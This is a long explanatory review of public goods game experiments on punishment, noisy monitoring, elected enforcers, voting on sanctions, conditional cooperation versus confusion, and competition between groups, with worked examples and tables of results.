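Weber and colleagues had students play the public goods game only once, so feuds could not develop. The Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less than the American and British students, but were about as willing to match what other people gave. The groups differed in their expectations. The American and British students expected others to contribute more and were more likely to expect punishment for free-riding. Weber and colleagues suspect that people bring these beliefs from everyday life. In the World Values Survey, about 5% of people in Britain and 20% in Morocco said that most people were trying to take advantage of them.

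If antisocial punishment differs between societies mainly in repeated games, people may learn it from how a group treats them, but the evidence from single-round games is inconsistent. Balliet and Van Lange list single-round games in which punishment had almost no effect on cooperation in six Russian samples and a modest positive effect in two Swiss samples. Some of the difference between these societies therefore appears without earlier quarrels within the group.

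People may respond differently to a fine partly because they hold different beliefs about honour. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) studied records of 128 preindustrial societies and survey data from 272 regions in 46 countries. Revenge was a more common way of enforcing cooperation where people believed in honour, meaning that an insult lowers a person's moral standing until he responds to it. A player who believes this could feel obliged to retaliate even for a fine he knows he deserved. Otto did not study antisocial punishment in games, so this link is only a possibility.

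The rules of the game can also change the outcome within a single culture. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe. In the standard public goods game, antisocial punishment again undermined cooperation. In the other game, where the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received from the project, participants punished significantly less, contributions rose substantially, and the groups ended up better off. Players may agree more easily on whom to punish in the second game because one low contributor reduces everyone's return.

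## What if cheating is hard to see, and does a chosen enforcer help?

In nearly all the punishment games described so far, players saw exactly what each member had contributed. People who share a real resource rarely know that much. A fisher may see a neighbour's boat leave at dawn without knowing what it caught, and a farmer whose well is running low can't tell which nearby pump is responsible. Members who punish on poor information will sometimes, and perhaps surprisingly often, punish people who did nothing wrong.

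### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose a group has 100 members, 80 of whom cooperate, and members see a signal of each person's behaviour that is wrong 10% of the time. The signal wrongly flags 8 of the 80 cooperators as cheats and correctly flags 18 of the 20 who do cheat. Of the 26 people flagged, 8 are innocent, or about 31%.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If c is the share of members who cooperate and e is the error rate, then:

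share of flagged members who are innocent = ce / (ce + (1 − c)(1 − e))

| Members who cooperate | Innocent share if 10% of signals are wrong | Innocent share if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |

If a group punishes everyone flagged as a cheat, a larger share of those punished will be innocent as cooperation rises, because there are fewer cheats to catch and more cooperators to flag by mistake. If members behave the same way in two rounds and the group punishes only those flagged in both, the innocent share in the first example falls from 31% to about 5%, but 19% of the cheats escape instead of 10%.

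### What groups do with bad information

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, expected people to punish less when they were unsure who had cheated. They had 192 students in Bonn play a public goods game for ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the usual 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each player also received 10 tokens a round that they could spend on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Depending on the treatment, players saw each other's contributions correctly 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. Incorrect signals showed a random number between 0 and 20.

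The table shows their results, except for the last row, which comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. The fees and fines are calculated from the average number of punishment points. Earnings would be 30 tokens if nobody contributed or punished, and 42 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished.

| Correct signals | Punishment possible? | Contribution (out of 20) | Fees and fines per player | Earnings |
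|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 16.8 | 3.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 4.3 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 5.5 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 0 | 35.3 |
| All | No | 9.2 | 0 | 35.5 |

Players punished more as their information got worse. When half the signals were wrong, they punished at 25% of their opportunities, compared with 13% when all the signals were right, though each punishment was slightly milder. They got only 10% of the possible gain from cooperation, while groups that could not punish got 44%.

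A 10% error rate barely affected contributions, but it cancelled the benefit of punishment. With accurate signals, groups that could punish raised their share of the possible gain from 42% in the first five rounds to 69% in the last five. With 10% errors, the share fell from 48% to 44%. Over the whole game, the extra contributions in these groups only just covered the fees and fines, so the groups earned about as much as those that could not punish.

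Mistaken fines also discouraged the people who received them. Each punishment point led below-average contributors to give about 0.7 tokens more in the next round, but everyone else to give about 0.5 tokens less. Grechenig and colleagues found no sign that these reactions weakened when information was poor, even though cooperators could then have blamed a fine on a bad signal.

Even with accurate information, punishment can take more than ten rounds to produce a net gain. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, therefore ran a 50-round game with 339 students in Sydney. In groups of three, players contributed either all of their 20 tokens or none, and each token contributed returned half a token to every member. In some groups, a public record wrongly showed 10% of contributors as having given nothing. It never showed a free-rider as a contributor.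 Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target in some groups and 6 in others.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, 10% error | Earnings, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Takes 3 per token | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Takes 6 per token | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With the error and the weaker punishment, players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They also earned less than the groups that could not punish, a difference that is significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Earnings leveled off in the second half of the game, so more rounds would probably not have raised them.

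The stronger punishment did better because it came closer to making free-riding unprofitable. A player gained 10 tokens by keeping her money. If the record showed that she had given nothing, she lost an average of about 7 tokens to the weaker punishment and 10 to the stronger one. But the stronger punishment also cost innocent players more tokens each time they were punished. Groups that used it contributed at a rate of about 80%, which implies that about 29% of the players recorded as giving nothing had given everything. On average, these groups did not earn significantly more than groups that could not punish.

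In a 2010 study by Gary Bornstein and Ori Weisel, players could see every contribution but not how much each person had available to give, so a small contribution might come from a poor member or a selfish one. According to Ambrus and Greiner, this uncertainty also reduced the benefits of punishment.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that a group with poor information should demand a high standard of proof, even if that means punishing nobody. They also advise against the common compromise of a milder penalty when the evidence is weaker. The Sydney results support that advice, since moderate punishment did worse than either severe punishment or none. But players could not talk in either experiment, so an accused member could not explain himself and the others could not compare what they had seen.

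### Who pays for the punishing?

Even when everyone can see who cheats, someone has to pay to punish them. A member who contributes but leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefits from cooperation without paying the fee. Researchers call this second-order free-riding. If people copy whoever earns the most, they will gradually stop punishing, and ordinary free-riding will return. The group could punish members who refuse to punish, but someone would have to pay for that too.

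One way to reduce the problem is to punish only when enough others will join in. In a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, group members first signal that they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others have also signaled. This keeps a lone punisher from wasting money on punishment that won't work. The model also assumes that punishing becomes cheaper as more people join in, as it did in Fehr and Gächter's game.

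Members can also pay into a punishment fund in advance, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared such funds with peer punishment in another 2010 model. A fund costs more than peer punishment when everyone behaves well, because members pay for it even when there is no one to punish. But members can see who has not paid, so the fund can punish second-order free-riders too. Under peer punishment, a group without cheats cannot tell which members would have punished one. In a 2012 experiment by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, most players preferred a fund to peer punishment, provided the fund also punished people who contributed to the project but not to the fund.

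An enforcement fund can be cheap if it pays for the right kind of enforcement. *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019), a survey of 38 experiments, describes a 2012 study by James Andreoni and Laura Gee in which groups of four could hire an enforcer who punished only the lowest contributor. To avoid punishment, each player has a reason to give a little more than the next, until everyone gives everything. Players got their money back if they did not raise enough to hire the enforcer. In the study, 85% of groups hired the enforcer, and these groups earned more than the others even after paying for it.

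### A single enforcer or a shared standard?

Putting one person in charge of punishment prevents several members from punishing the same free-rider, and it takes the power to punish away from members who would use it against cooperators. An experiment that Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams published in 2017 suggests that a group can get much of this benefit without an enforcer. Players repeatedly chose among four versions of a public goods game. One had no punishment and another had ordinary peer punishment. In the other two, players first stated how much they thought everyone should contribute and saw the average answer. In one of these, players could then punish each other, and in the other they left punishment to a member they had elected.

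Players almost never chose ordinary peer punishment, and they soon abandoned the game without punishment. About half settled in the version with an elected enforcer and half in the version with peer punishment and a stated standard. Contributions in both were between 90 and 100% from the start, so players rarely needed to punish anyone. Agreeing on what counts as cheating seems to have mattered more than who did the punishing. However, players chose which version to play, so those who joined these two may have been more cooperative to begin with.

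An enforcer who sees the same unreliable signals as everyone else can't tell who is innocent any better than they can. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between groups with no punishment, peer punishment or an enforcer drawn at random from outside the group. By the end, more than 80% of players had chosen either kind of punishment when at least nine in ten signals were correct, and more than 60% had done so when only half were correct. As the signals got worse, the advantage of punishment shrank, and some of the differences in contributions and earnings were no longer statistically significant.

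Voting on punishment seems to help even when information is poor. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that it led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not the record of contributions contained errors. They also compared voting with punishment decided by a single member, and concluded that voting helps mainly by preventing antisocial punishment. A spiteful member can no longer fine a cooperator without support from others, so punishment depends more on what members contribute.

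### Do people choose to live under sanctions?

Most people avoid sanctions at first. In the 2006 experiment that Lo Iacono and colleagues later repeated, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose before each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Only 37% began in the group with sanctions, where they contributed 64% of their tokens, while the rest contributed 37% of theirs. Players could see how both groups were doing and gradually moved to the one with sanctions. By the last round, 93% were in that group and contributed 97% of their tokens.

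These results depend partly on people being free to move. In a 2014 follow-up by the same researchers, in which players could punish but not reward, contributions averaged 91% among players who had chosen punishment and 54% among players who had it imposed on them. The newcomers had seen that the group worked and knew what its members expected. Gürerk ran another version in which players saw the results of earlier sessions before they chose. The share who joined the punishment group in the first round rose from 31% to 54%, so some of the early reluctance probably came from pessimism about how the group would do.

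Players who stayed out of Gürerk's group with sanctions also missed the benefits of its cooperation. When outsiders share those benefits, as they do with a treaty to limit pollution, staying out is much more attractive. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied this problem in 2009 with groups of four. Players first said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything to the group project. Those willing to join then learned how many were willing, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Players outside it could contribute as little as they liked.

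Suppose each of four players has 20 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.65 to every player. If three join and contribute all their tokens while the fourth gives nothing, the members finish with 39 tokens each, nearly twice the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. The outsider finishes with 59. Selfish members should still accept this arrangement, because they gain however well the outsider does.

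Players often refused to set up the organisation. With a high return on each token, it went ahead 61% of the time, and all four players had joined in 69% of those cases. With a low return, the figures were 43% and 83%. Many groups gave up immediate gains by rejecting profitable organisations that left someone out. Players became more likely to do this over time, and only organisations that included everyone became more common. They may have objected to the inequality or been holding out for the fourth player to join.

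Dannenberg and Gallier found the same contrast across the wider literature. In experiments where only members benefited from their cooperation, the share of players choosing the rules that favoured cooperation rose from 43% at their first choice to 84% at their last. Where outsiders also benefited, the share went from 51% to 49%. A less demanding agreement can attract more members. In one experiment with groups of ten, 40% of players were initially willing to join an agreement that required members to do what was best for them jointly, while 64% were willing to join one that required only what the least ambitious member proposed. Willingness to join either agreement fell over time.

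Cost also deters people from adopting rules that would pay for themselves. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg let groups of five vote repeatedly on whether to change a prisoner's dilemma so that full cooperation became an equilibrium. When the change was free, about half the groups adopted it in the first vote, and all did from the second vote onwards. When it carried a fixed cost, no group adopted it in the first vote, and only half ever did.

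### Does voting for a rule make people follow it?

People who vote for a rule tend to follow it better than people who have it imposed on them. Ostrom's groups that voted for punishment, for example, broke very few agreements. But people who vote for a rule may be more cooperative in the first place, and members also learn from a successful vote that the others want to cooperate.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman separated these effects in a 2010 experiment. Groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine made cooperation the best response to a partner who cooperated, though players who expected defection still did best to defect. The computer sometimes followed the group's vote and sometimes ignored it, so the researchers could compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same rule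 but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

In the next round, 72% of players cooperated in groups that chose the fine, 50% in groups where the computer imposed it, and 18% in groups that rejected it. The researchers attribute 66% of the gap between groups that chose the fine and groups that rejected it to the fine itself, and 8% to differences between the people who voted for and against it. What players learned from the result of the vote made almost no difference. The remaining 26% seems to come from having chosen the rule democratically.

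This last effect varies widely between experiments. Carlo Gallier used the same method in Germany to study a fine that was too small to deter a selfish player. He attributed only 5% of the gap to democracy, and 45% to what players learned about each other from the vote. In an experiment with students and workers in China, contributions under a similar fine were almost identical whether the group had chosen it (59%) or not (60%).

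Giving people a choice also means some groups will reject a useful rule and then do badly. Dannenberg and Gallier compared average cooperation when players could choose whether to adopt a rule with average cooperation when everyone had to accept it. In the 17 experimental treatments that allowed this comparison, choice clearly raised cooperation in 2, made little difference in 6 and lowered cooperation in 9. The case for a vote is therefore strongest where most people are likely to vote yes, or where nobody has the power to impose the rule.

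### What keeps the enforcer honest?

An enforcer can take bribes, settle private scores or neglect the job. If cooperation needs enforcers and enforcers also have to cooperate, it isn't obvious how enforcement gets started. In *The social leverage effect*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) argue that getting enforcers to do their job can be much easier than getting everyone else to cooperate, so a concern for reputation too weak to sustain cooperation directly can still sustain it indirectly, by motivating enforcers.

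Their example comes from rural Japan, where villagers shared forests that each was tempted to overuse. It was hard to watch everyone in the forest, so villages hired "detectives" to catch and fine offenders. The villages then had to make sure the detectives did not ask for bribes or impose unfair fines. But there were only a few detectives, and one who abused his power was likely to be found out and lose his reputation.

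In the mathematical model, people sometimes have a chance to cheat someone who has trusted them, and at other times a chance to contribute to an institution. In both cases, the only reward for behaving well is that others may see it and trust them in future. How hard it is for reputation alone to keep people honest depends on a simple ratio:

difficulty = c / (p × q × r)

Here c is the cost of being honest, p is the chance that others will see the honesty, q is the chance of being in a position to be trusted in the next round, and r is the gain from being trusted. The ratio is also the lowest patience at which honesty can be worthwhile, where patience runs from 0 for someone who ignores the future to 1 for someone who values it as much as the present. If the ratio is above 1, honesty isn't worthwhile for anyone.

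In the main numerical example, p is 0.25, q is 0.5 and r is 2. If honesty costs 0.4, the difficulty is 1.6, and reputation alone can't prevent cheating. Contributing to the institution costs a third as much, and others are three times as likely to see it, so the difficulty of contributing is only about 0.18 and even fairly impatient people have a reason to do it. The institution spends half of what it collects on fining cheats and half on watching for them, which makes honesty worthwhile for more people.

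How well the institution works depends on how much fining and monitoring each contribution produces. When each unit contributed produced three units of fines and monitoring, some cooperation survived even at difficulties above 3, but when it produced only a third of a unit, the institution made little difference. The population must also be fairly patient, or few people will contribute. Where people are already patient and cooperation is easy, the institution wastes a little money.

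Lie-Panis and colleagues assume that contributing to the institution always demands less of people than honesty in their original dealings, and is easier to observe. That was plausible for a few detectives in a Japanese village but is less so for an official who can take a bribe in private. The model also leaves out people who use the institution for their own gain. If an enforcer's misconduct is as hard to detect as the cheating he is supposed to stop, a group that hires him has to detect both.

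## Are participants acting on reciprocity and trust, or on confusion?

Fines and paid enforcers can give selfish people a reason to cooperate, but players also contribute in games that have neither. Most economists attribute this to conditional cooperation, meaning that people give because they expect others to. A smaller group of researchers thinks many players misunderstand the game and contribute because they believe it will earn them money. It is hard to tell from ordinary play which explanation is right, because players usually learn what others gave at the same time as they learn their own earnings.

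### Asking players for a complete plan

A single contribution doesn't show whether a player is generous or just optimistic about the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, addressed this with the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. They had 44 students in Zurich play the usual four-person public goods game once. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table with what they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens.

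A die roll then selected one member of each group. The other three gave their ordinary contributions, and the selected member gave whatever her table listed for their average. For example, if the three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6. If she had written 5 in the row for 6, she gave 5 and the project held 23 tokens. Anyone might be selected, so any entry could cost the player who wrote it money. A selfish player who understood the game would write zero in every row.

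Thirteen of the 44 students (30%) did that. Another 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and gave less beyond that, and three followed other patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest tended to give less than the others, and 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the others' average.

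Thöni and Volk (*Conditional cooperation*, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found the same broad pattern. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games*, 2026) report the pooled shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free-riders and 10.4% players whose contributions rise and then fall as others give more. Hardly anyone gives a substantial amount regardless of what others do.

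### How slight undermatching destroys cooperation

Suppose four players each give 12 tokens in the first round, and each always expects the others to give what they gave in the previous round. If all four exactly match the average they expect from the others, they give 12 tokens in every round. If each gives 90% of that average, contributions fall to 10.8 in the second round, 9.7 in the third, and so on. The table also shows what happens when three players match exactly and the fourth never gives anything.

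| Round | Four players who give 90% of the others' average | Four players who give 80% | Three exact matchers with one free-rider (each matcher's contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A free-rider speeds up the decline, but cooperation also decays without one. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded in the 2010 version of their study that undermatching is the main cause of the decline, ahead of differences between types of player and changes in what players expected of each other. By their account, everyone eventually free-rides even though most people are not selfish.

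This explanation assumes that people's tables stay the same as they gain experience. The Zurich students filled in a hypothetical second table at the end of the session, and it was almost identical to the first. But they had not yet played repeated rounds. In a 2020 experiment by Luciano Andreozzi, Matteo Ploner and Ali Saral, the preference for conditional cooperation weakened with experience.

People's behaviour over many rounds is also less steady than the tables suggest. Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated games, grouping players whose contributions rose and fell in similar patterns, even if in different rounds. They classed 21.4% as "Switchers", who often moved between cooperating and defecting. Switchers who defected often returned to cooperating on their own, so a partner who waited a little could avoid an unnecessary breakdown in cooperation.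 Earlier studies had classed many such players as "confused" or "other".

### What reciprocity and inequity aversion predict

Simple altruism can't explain why people contribute more when others do. Each token costs its giver 0.6 and gives the other three players a total of 1.2, whatever anyone else does. An altruist who values other people's money more than half as much as his own should therefore give everything in every row of the table, and one who values it less should give nothing.

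Theories of strong reciprocity instead hold that people respond to how others have behaved. A strong reciprocator rewards cooperation and punishes free-riding at a cost, even with no later gain. In the theory of inequity aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people dislike unequal earnings, however the inequality came about:

satisfaction = own earnings − α × (average amount others are ahead) − β × (average amount others are behind)

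Fehr and Schmidt assume that people's dislike of being ahead (β) is below 1 and no stronger than their dislike of being behind (α). In the game with a return of 0.4, if the other three players contribute equally, a player who gives one token less than each of them gains 0.6 tokens but moves one token ahead of each. She therefore matches them only if her β is above 0.6.

If one of the other three gives nothing, a player who gives her last token stays level with two people but falls further behind the free-rider. Giving it is worthwhile only if (2β − α)/3 is greater than 0.6, which the theory's assumptions rule out. Among people who dislike inequality in this way, one known free-rider is enough to end contributions unless someone can punish him.

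The two theories also differ about punishment. An inequity-averse player fines people who earn more than she does, whether they got richer by luck or by cheating. She does so only if the fine is larger than the fee she pays to impose it, because otherwise the gap does not shrink. A strong reciprocator fines people who have behaved badly, even if the gap stays the same, but does not fine people who were only lucky. Players in Sefton, Shupp and Walker's game spent money on punishment even though each token they spent took only one token from the target, which fits reciprocity or anger better than a dislike of inequality. Neither theory in its simple form explains why some people fine members who gave more than they did.

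If strong reciprocity is a single trait, the people who cooperate conditionally should also be the ones who punish free-riders. In an experiment with 628 participants, Albrecht and his colleagues found this was true of most people. But a sizeable share of free-riders punished other free-riders, and some conditional cooperators never punished anyone. In a further experiment, having members who punished free-riders mattered more for a group's cooperation than having conditional cooperators.

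### Where trust comes in

Trust here means expecting others to cooperate, so a conditional cooperator with no trust behaves just like a free-rider. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Balliet and Van Lange found that people who trusted others more cooperated more, and that the link was stronger when private and joint interests conflicted more sharply. Much of this evidence is correlational, so the link may arise partly because some people expect others to act as they themselves intend to.

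Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows mathematically how trust could matter even among people who are only weakly altruistic. In his model of the prisoner's dilemma, each player values the partner's earnings at some fraction of her own. Take a game in which both players earn 8 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 9 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. A player who values her partner's money at 0.3 of her own compares these totals:

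| She expects her partner to | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.4 | 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 9.0 |
| Defect | 0 + 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2 |

Two such players will both cooperate if they trust each other and both defect if they don't. Observers who saw only the defection might wrongly conclude that the players were selfish. This result holds only if a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than she gains by exploiting a cooperator. Hashidate also shows that, in this model, a player who doubts her own judgement enough will defect even when her best guess is that her partner will cooperate.

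### People who cooperate with computers

The evolutionary biologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his co-authors doubt that the tables show a wish for fairness. If players give because they care about other people, they should stop when the other players are computers that keep no money. *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used computer partners to separate confusion from social motives. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) combined computer partners with the strategy method and found the same types of player as in games between people. Players who misunderstood how to earn the most also tended to contribute more.

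That experiment had only 72 participants, so Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) tested 845 in Lausanne for *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*. Each participant filled in one table for human partners and another for computers that would choose at random. Participants were told that their contributions to the computer groups would not affect anyone else's earnings.

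| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

About 65% of participants cooperated conditionally with both humans and computers, while only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and gave computers nothing. The 7% group was strictly defined, since it excluded anyone who gave a computer a token in even one of the 21 rows. But average giving also differed little, as participants gave computers 89% as much as they gave people.

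The table may encourage people to vary their answers, because they answer the same question 21 times with only one number changing. Some participants may also have applied habits from everyday life to a machine, or doubted that their partners were really computers. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept these possibilities but reply that the same habits and doubts could also affect how people play with supposedly human partners. They do not claim that confusion explains everything.

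Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided computer partners. Their participants always played with people who would receive real money, and they filled in a series of tables, each of which removed one possible motive:

- The standard table responded to what the group's other members had chosen to give.
- In the next, people outside the group had chosen those contributions, so the members deserved neither thanks nor blame.
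- In another, a computer chose them at random, so there was no human behaviour to imitate.
- In the last, the rows listed random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution, so responding to them could not make earnings more equal.

People still gave more when the irrelevant numbers were higher. That response was about two-thirds as strong as in the standard table. Dislike of inequality accounted for about a quarter of the standard response, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost none. When different people completed the first and last tables, the unexplained share was 59%, or 45% among those who clearly understood the instructions. These shares assume that the motives simply add together. Even so, they count against the view that people contribute to repay others' kindness, though they don't show whether reciprocity drives punishment.

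### Disappointment or learning?

If players are confused, contributions may decline because people gradually learn that contributing loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested this with 616 people in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, players saw their group members' contributions, their own earnings, both, or neither, depending on which group they were in.

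Cooperators who give less out of disappointment need to know what others gave, while confused players who give less as they learn the game need to know what they earned. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of players' tokens when players saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only contributions. The decline among players who saw only contributions was not significantly faster than in groups that saw neither. Players who see only their earnings can work out what the others gave, so they might be disappointed too. But showing players their earnings as well as contributions also sped up the decline, by 1.5 percentage points a round, compared with showing contributions alone, even though anyone who understood the game could have calculated those earnings.

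Before these rounds, 82% of the participants had contributed to a group of computers. Afterwards, only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others give. Asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes. Participants lost nothing by answering inaccurately, but people have little reason to pretend to be selfish.

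Burton-Chellew and West also favoured learning in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, their 2021 analysis of 237 published games. Learning would help explain why contributions in Isaac, Walker and Thomas's 1984 experiment fell much less when each token returned more to its contributor, since a smaller loss is harder to notice. But people who care about others would also give more when giving is cheaper, so that comparison alone can't decide between the two accounts.

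### The replies

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested the role of confusion by telling some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. This made no significant difference to their tables, their expectations or their contributions in a repeated game. If ignorance of the best strategy were the main reason for contributing, the information should have reduced contributions, unless players failed to absorb it.

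Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the game's financial incentives and tracked how players' tables changed. About a quarter of participants were "strong" conditional cooperators, and the researchers attribute their behaviour to following a norm rather than to confusion or a dislike of inequality.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained players more thoroughly than the 2016 experiment had. Players then gave more in games with humans than in games with computers, and the mix of player types differed significantly between the two. Wang and colleagues think social norms may explain most of what players still gave to computers.

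Much of the argument since then has been about how to measure understanding. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had given 30 tokens in total, and only 2.5 to 4% of participants answered incorrectly. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the same trained players in the second of the two experiments gave the wrong answer to the 2016 question, which asked whether the best contribution depends on what others give. Some may have believed that their choice could influence the others within the same round. In an earlier study of 2,042 people, about 40% failed a question much like Wang and colleagues'.

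In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues could not show that training had reduced confusion, because they did not run a comparison group with the older, shorter training. The wording of the game also affects how many people misunderstand it. Wang, Li and colleagues answer in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

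Players' own reports don't resolve the disagreement. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, a 2024 experiment, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and their contributions did not look random. But someone who wrongly believes that matching others is profitable wouldn't feel confused or choose at random either. In 2026, Hausladen and colleagues still described the question as unresolved, with many researchers accepting that contributions reflect a mixture of confusion and social preferences.

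### What holds on either reading

Confusion is a serious problem for claims about how many people are fair-minded. The strategy method classes 61% of players as conditional cooperators, but many of them would probably respond in much the same way to a computer or a random number. Contributions in silent games are therefore poor evidence of altruism on their own.

The effects of talk are harder to attribute to confusion. Discussion improved the Namibian villagers' understanding of the rules and still raised their contributions. The Amsterdam students' game had only four possible outcomes, so there was less to misunderstand, yet free conversation greatly increased cooperation. Confusion about the payoffs could explain these results only if conversation increased it.

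Punishment should raise contributions whether participants are acting on reciprocity and trust or on confusion, because even a selfish player who misunderstands the project can see that a fine costs money. But a mistaken belief that contributing is profitable doesn't explain why anyone would pay to punish a stranger they will never meet again, since the fee is an obvious loss. Fehr and Gächter's results are therefore better evidence of a willingness to punish than of a willingness to give.

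Both explanations also predict that contributions will decline without communication or punishment, but they imply different remedies. If people give less because they are disappointed in others, evidence that others are still contributing should slow the decline. If they are learning that they lose 0.6 on each token they contribute, such evidence will do little, and the group will need to change the payoff from contributing.

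## What does competition between groups do to cooperation within them?

Competition with another group can change the payoff from contributing, and people usually contribute more to their own group when it has a rival. Whether this makes anyone better off depends on what the contributions produce. The Max Planck Society, in *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011), suggests that villages could compete to save the most energy. The savings would be worth having whichever village won. Heine and Strobel (2020), in *Reward and punishment in a team contest*, give the example of architects' offices competing for the contract to build an opera house. The staff of each office may work hard for one another, but only one office gets the contract and the others have wasted their effort.

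### When contributions are useful in themselves

In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) studied the first kind of competition with 192 students in Finland. The students played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. The experimenters doubled whatever a group contributed and divided it equally, so a player got back half of each token she put in. The computer formed new groups at random every round.

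Each student played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds with an added competition. In the competition, the computer paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The poorer group paid the richer one twice the difference, and the members of each group shared the loss or gain equally.

A player in the competition who contributes one more token gets half a token back from the project and another half through the competition, so she breaks even. Each of her three teammates gains a whole token, and each of the four rivals loses half a token. The eight players together gain one token, the same as they would without the competition, because the competition only transfers tokens between the groups.

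Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 333 tokens with competition and 251 without it. Average earnings per round are 20 tokens plus the average contribution, so these figures imply contributions of about 13 tokens a round with competition and 5 without. Contributions fell from round to round when groups did not compete, but stayed nearly constant when they did. Puurtinen and Mappes contrast competition with peer punishment, which often lowers earnings by more than the extra cooperation raises them.

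Earlier experiments also suggested that competition between groups increases cooperation within them. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviews three of them. In the first, players chose once whether to contribute, and competition between groups made them more likely to do so. The second found the same effect in a real task, picking oranges, where workers differed in ability and could adjust their effort as they worked. Tan and Bolle (2007) and Burton-Chellew, Ross-Gillespie and West (2010) also found more cooperation in competing teams.

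### Better incentives or team spirit?

Team spirit is not needed to explain why the Finnish students contributed more when their groups competed. Contributing a token cost a student half a token without competition and nothing with it, so a selfish student in a competing group would have been indifferent between contributing and keeping her tokens.

*No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* raises a similar objection to the wider literature. A prize for the better group also creates a threshold, since a group that contributes enough earns something extra. When the researchers offered groups a bonus for reaching a threshold without having to beat another group, cooperation rose about as much as it did in competitions. This suggests that organisers could often get the benefit of a contest by setting a target instead.

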